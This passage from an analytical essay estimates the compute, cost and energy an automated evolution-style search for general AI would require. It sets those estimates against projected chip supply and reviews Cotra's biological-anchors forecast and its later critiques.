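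If the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is wrong by a factor of three, the 5x date moves by only eight months and the 2.5x date by 14 months. The uncertainty about evolution matters far more:

| What the search needs | FLOP | Years at 5x | Years at 2.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A genome-like design that trains well | 10^33 | 9 | 15 |
| Evolution with savings of five orders of magnitude | 10^36 | 13 | 23 |
| Nervous systems alone | 10^41 | 20 | 35 |
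| The same with six hard steps and Hanson's median case | 2 x 10^44 | 25 | 44 |
| Nervous systems and a copy of Minecraft for each animal | 5 x 10^48 | 31 | 55 |

All these dates assume that growth continues at the same rate until the gap closes. Money and energy are the simplest checks on that assumption.

### What 10^41 FLOP would cost

To convert FLOP into dollars, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, divide the number of operations by what a chip achieves in an hour and multiply by the hourly price. A GB200, one of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, rented for $3.30 an hour in August 2025, according to a survey cited in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). With the same peak speed and utilisation as in the estimate for GPT-6 Astra, the cost is:

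10^41 / (2.5 x 10^15 x 0.35 x 3,600) x $3.30 = $1.0 x 10^23

Epoch AI describes $1 trillion as almost 1 percent of gross world product, so world output is roughly $110 trillion a year. The search would therefore cost about a billion times annual world output. By the same formula, GPT-6 Astra's run cost about $1 billion.

Using a different chip price hardly changes this. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median on-demand price of the newest group of chips reached $5.45 an hour in November 2026, up from $2.12 two years earlier. At $5.45, the search would cost 1.6 billion times world output. Training with 8-bit numbers would roughly halve the cost.

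Electricity leads to a similar result. Epoch AI puts the power draw of a GB200 at about 2,090 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment but not cooling:

10^41 / (2.5 x 10^15 x 0.35) x 2,090 = 2.4 x 10^29 joules

The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 1.1 x 10^20 joules. The search would use about two billion years' worth, or one billion with 8-bit numbers. The Earth would take more than 40,000 years to receive the larger amount of energy from the Sun.

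More efficient chips would not reduce the search's energy use enough to make it practical. If energy efficiency keeps improving 1.28x a year, the search would still need about 15 million years of today's electricity in 2046. Chips that erase information as they work also have a physical minimum energy use, the Landauer limit, which is about 2.9 x 10^-21 joules per erased bit at room temperature. Using Erdil's figure of 100 to 1,000 erasures per FLOP, the search would need 270 to 2,700 years of today's electricity even on chips that reached this limit. Only reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle use less.

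### Why the 20-year date fails

The 5x growth rate comes mostly from higher spending. If compute per dollar grows 1.49x a year, spending on the largest run has to grow 3.4x a year to sustain the 5x rate. Starting from $1 billion in September 2026, spending would reach 1 percent of today's world output in mid-2032 and all of it in spring 2036. The largest run would then use about 5 x 10^33 FLOP, more than seven orders of magnitude short of the target.

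The same problem applies to run length. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. If run length kept growing 1.4x a year from 90 days, a run would last about two centuries by 2046.

A more careful projection would have spending rise to 1 percent of world output and then grow only with the economy, at perhaps 3 percent a year. A single run would then reach 10^41 FLOP around 2086, but only if chip performance per dollar improved by about ten orders of magnitude. Cotra expected the improvement to level off after six. If performance per dollar improved by six orders of magnitude from today, 1 percent of today's world output would buy about 10^36 FLOP, which is too little for the search.

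If supply grows 5x a year, it would reach the lowest estimate of the need, 10^33 FLOP, in 2035, when the run would cost about 30 percent of today's world output. At 2.5x a year, supply would reach it in late 2041, but the run would then cost only about 2 percent of that output. A genome-like design that trains well could therefore become affordable within a few decades, although nobody knows how to build one.

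### What a search could afford in 2030

It may be more useful to start from the compute a developer could plausibly buy and ask how efficient the search would have to be. The two projections for the largest run at the end of 2030 are 5 x 10^28 and 10^30 FLOP. If chip prices keep falling at their recent rate, these runs would cost about $10 billion and $190 billion. A search would have to use 2 x 10^12 times less compute than evolution did to fit within the smaller run, or 10^11 times less to fit within the larger one.

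Suppose a search needed only a thousandth of evolution's population and could judge a design after a day instead of five years. It would still take about 6 x 10^34 FLOP, which is 60,000 to a million times more than will be available. Copying trained networks between generations might save more compute, but nobody has measured how much.

A fixed budget also forces a choice between testing many candidates and testing each one thoroughly. This is how 10^30 FLOP would divide among the numbers of candidates in some past searches:

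| Candidates | FLOP for each | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 1.3 x 10^28 | 13 runs of GPT-6 Astra |
| 12,800 (Zoph and Le) | 8 x 10^25 | Four runs of GPT-4 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^24 | A human brain's computation up to age 32 |
| 10^13 (AutoML-Zero) | 10^17 | A fifth of AlexNet's run |

With the lower budget, each candidate would get a twentieth as much. On the faster projection, an architecture search as broad as Zoph and Le's could be possible in 2030 with every candidate trained on more compute than GPT-4 was. A blind search over ten trillion programs would have to judge each one with less compute than a 2012 image classifier used. Whether a search becomes practical therefore depends on how many candidates it has to try and how quickly a good one can be identified.

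### Which computers to count

The calculations so far have compared the search with a single training run. That comparison may be too strict, because a search consists of trial runs, which a developer would pay for from its whole research budget.

Research budgets are several times the cost of final training runs. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI's spending with that of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers whose stock market filings disclosed their spending on compute for research and development (R&D). They estimated the cost of each company's final training runs from the FLOP used to train the models it released.

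| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (year to September 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (year to June 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These shares are rough estimates. For example, about 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated final-run spending went to one video model, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. A dollar spent on experiments also buys fewer FLOP than a dollar spent on final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs or when a job fails.

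Denain and Wu suggest that companies trailing the leaders can skip many experiments because they can see what worked elsewhere. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. If the idea is right, an expensive search would be more practical, since only one developer would have to pay for it before others could train the design it found.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025. OpenAI is the easiest case because it disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power. Epoch AI converted this to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's cloud spending gave 1.64 million. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are much less certain because their parent companies also use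 chips for advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and running models for users (inference). R&D had a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025.

The table below shows how much computation each supply could perform in a year at 35 percent utilisation, a generous assumption for research. The first row shows GPT-6 Astra's actual training run.

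| Supply | H100-equivalents | FLOP | Orders of magnitude short of 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's run | 250,000 | 9.4 x 10^26 | 14.0 |
| OpenAI's R&D chips | 900,000 | 1.0 x 10^28 | 13.0 |
| All of OpenAI's chips | 1.7 million | 1.9 x 10^28 | 12.7 |
| Five leading developers | 6.1 million | 6.8 x 10^28 | 12.2 |
| All AI chips in operation | 16 million | 1.8 x 10^29 | 11.8 |

H100-equivalents are a rough guide because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines them by rated peak 8-bit speed, and real performance can differ. But even a twofold error would be small compared with the gap of 14 orders of magnitude. Using every AI chip in the world instead of the chips for one run closes 2.3 of those orders. At the end of 2025, all the world's AI chips together would have needed more than 500 billion years to do 10^41 operations.

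OpenAI's R&D chips are the most reasonable supply to count, because a developer that gave its inference chips to a search would lose the revenue that pays for them. The R&D chips are already needed to develop the next models, so a search might get a tenth of them, which would bring the supply back to about the size of GPT-6 Astra's training run.

Running the search for many years would also help only modestly. When the supply of compute grows 2.5x a year, all earlier years together provide only two-thirds as much as the latest one. A search that started decades early would finish less than a year sooner than one that waited until there were enough chips to complete it in a year.

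### How Cotra turned compute into dates

Researchers have compared available compute with a biological benchmark for decades. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. All three based their predictions on how many operations per second a human brain performs. Cotra instead asked how much compute it would take to train a system like a brain, and she allowed for better algorithms.

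As Epoch AI explains, her calculation has five steps:

1. Combine the six anchors into one probability distribution for the compute that transformative AI would need with 2020 methods.
2. Lower the requirement as algorithms improve, halving it every two to three years up to a limit that depends on the anchor.
3. Halve the price of compute about every 2.5 years, until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude.
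4. Let spending on one run rise quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy.
5. For each year, work out the probability that the affordable compute is at least as large as the requirement.

The resulting probability was about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050.

A short calculation gives a date close to that one. The middle neural network anchor, which has the largest weight, is about 3 x 10^34 FLOP, or 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. If algorithms and prices each improve twofold every 2.5 years and spending doubles every two years, effective compute grows about 2.5x a year, or 0.39 orders of magnitude. At that rate, closing the gap takes 28 years from 2020, until 2048.

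### Why 2050 now looks late

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast. He thinks she was right about most things, including the importance of compute and the growth in spending, but that her forecast date is probably about 20 years too late. By 2022, she had moved her median to 2040.

Alexander traces most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would reduce the compute needed for a given result by about 1.3x a year, but later data from Epoch AI suggested 3x. Cotra had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate because she expected progress to be harder on a transformative task than on a narrow benchmark. She had also warned that she had spent less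 time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

According to the figures Alexander uses, effective compute grew 10.7x a year, while Cotra and a later forecaster, Tom Davidson, had expected about 3.6x. Physical compute alone grew about 3.6x a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, faster algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference between actual and expected growth. Most of the rest came from physical compute, which grew faster than expected partly because neither forecaster had allowed for longer training runs.

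Growing compute by the 11 orders of magnitude would take 20 years at 3.6x a year, ending in 2040, or 11 years at 10.7x a year, ending in 2031.

The 3x rate for algorithms is uncertain, because Ho and colleagues' estimate is disputed. If the rate is right, matching GPT-6 Astra's training run with 2020 methods would have taken about 10^30 FLOP. That is between Cotra's lifetime anchor, 10^28, and the lowest of her neural network anchors, 10^32. If a model trained with about this much compute proves transformative, the true requirement for a hand-designed network was near the bottom of Cotra's range.

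Davidson's 2023 model added the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox published a report card on that model and recalculated it with newer data, which gave a date of about 2030.

Epoch AI's growth figures explain only part of this change, though Alexander credits it to them. On their own, they moved the date to late 2034. Crox also judged that AI models of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, which lowered the forecasting model's compute requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 x 10^32 effective FLOP. The 2030 date therefore depends partly on a rough guess about how useful the AI models of 2024 were.

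### Whether the anchors mean anything

According to one reply to Alexander's review, the problem lies in the anchors themselves. A chain of rough guesses can still give a useful answer if each guess is relevant to the question. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel, and the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But if one guess is irrelevant, careful work on the others can't make the result useful. The reply's main example is the evolution anchor, because the computation in worms' nervous systems seems to have no bearing on how humans evolved.

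Alexander argues in defence that the anchors barely affect the forecast. He says the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, so the median would hardly change if only the most plausible anchor were kept, which is a network like a human brain that has to handle tasks lasting hours to days. He misstates the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, four orders of magnitude above Cotra's median, but the error doesn't affect his argument.

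That defence works for Cotra's median but not for an automated search, where the evolution anchor is the whole estimate and nothing cancels its errors. Most of the 10^21 worms alive at any time were not ancestors of humans. If a search could follow only the human line and so needed a million times fewer animals (an invented figure), the requirement would fall to 10^35 FLOP. But a blind search could not identify that line in advance, so it would have to use compute on many branches that did not lead to general intelligence. The other species were also part of the environment in which the human line evolved.

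The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper forever, any requirement will eventually be affordable, even a simulation of all animal evolution. Alexander thinks the objection no longer matters much, since AI seems on track to reach general intelligence before chips stop improving. But it still applies to a search that needs 10^41 FLOP, because even the 2086 date depends on chips improving by ten more orders of magnitude.

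### Whether progress on language models carries over to search

Better algorithms are the main reason Cotra's forecast looks late, and they might make the dates in this comparison too late as well. The compute needed for language models may have fallen by a factor of 3 a year. If that progress carries over to a search at the same rate, and supply grows 2.5x a year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 7.5 a year, and closing 14 orders of magnitude takes 16 years instead of 35. The search would then become possible in late 2042, when it would need about 2 x 10^33 FLOP and cost about 4 percent of today's world output.

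Much of the measured progress probably does not carry over to a search from simple beginnings. It came largely from the transformer, a better balance between model size and data, and better selection of human text, and the search would have to discover equivalents of these. If people supply the transformer at the start, the compute the search needs falls once but doesn't keep falling every year.

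Better learners also can't reduce the computation needed to simulate the world. In POET, the robot's controllers may have accounted for only about a 400th of the computation. If so, controllers that needed no computation would have reduced the total by less than 1 percent.

Cotra's reason for expecting slower progress also applies better to search than it did to language models. She pointed out that researchers improve quickly on a benchmark they can measure, but nobody can measure the compute needed for a transformative model until someone has trained one. For language models, text prediction turned out to be a good substitute measure. Clune argues that no score reliably shows which early steps lead to general intelligence, so an open-ended search has no comparable substitute.

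However, there is some evidence that search methods can keep improving for decades, at least on problems with a clear score. Cotra also cited progress on mixed integer programs, optimisation problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers and software has to search through many combinations. On fixed hardware, the time the best commercial software needed to solve a standard set of these problems halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. This is a speedup of 1.9x a year, or nearly 700,000-fold over the whole period.

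Progress on language models also carries over directly to a search in which a language model proposes the changes, as in AlphaEvolve, but the evolution anchor doesn't apply to that kind of search.

A direct test would be to repeat one search from simple beginnings, such as AutoML-Zero's, every year or two and record how much compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. The search space would have to stay the same, because people could otherwise make the search look more efficient by narrowing it. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, the 2042 date would be worth taking seriously. If it hardly fell while language models kept improving, forecasters should count only physical FLOP in the comparison, not effective compute.
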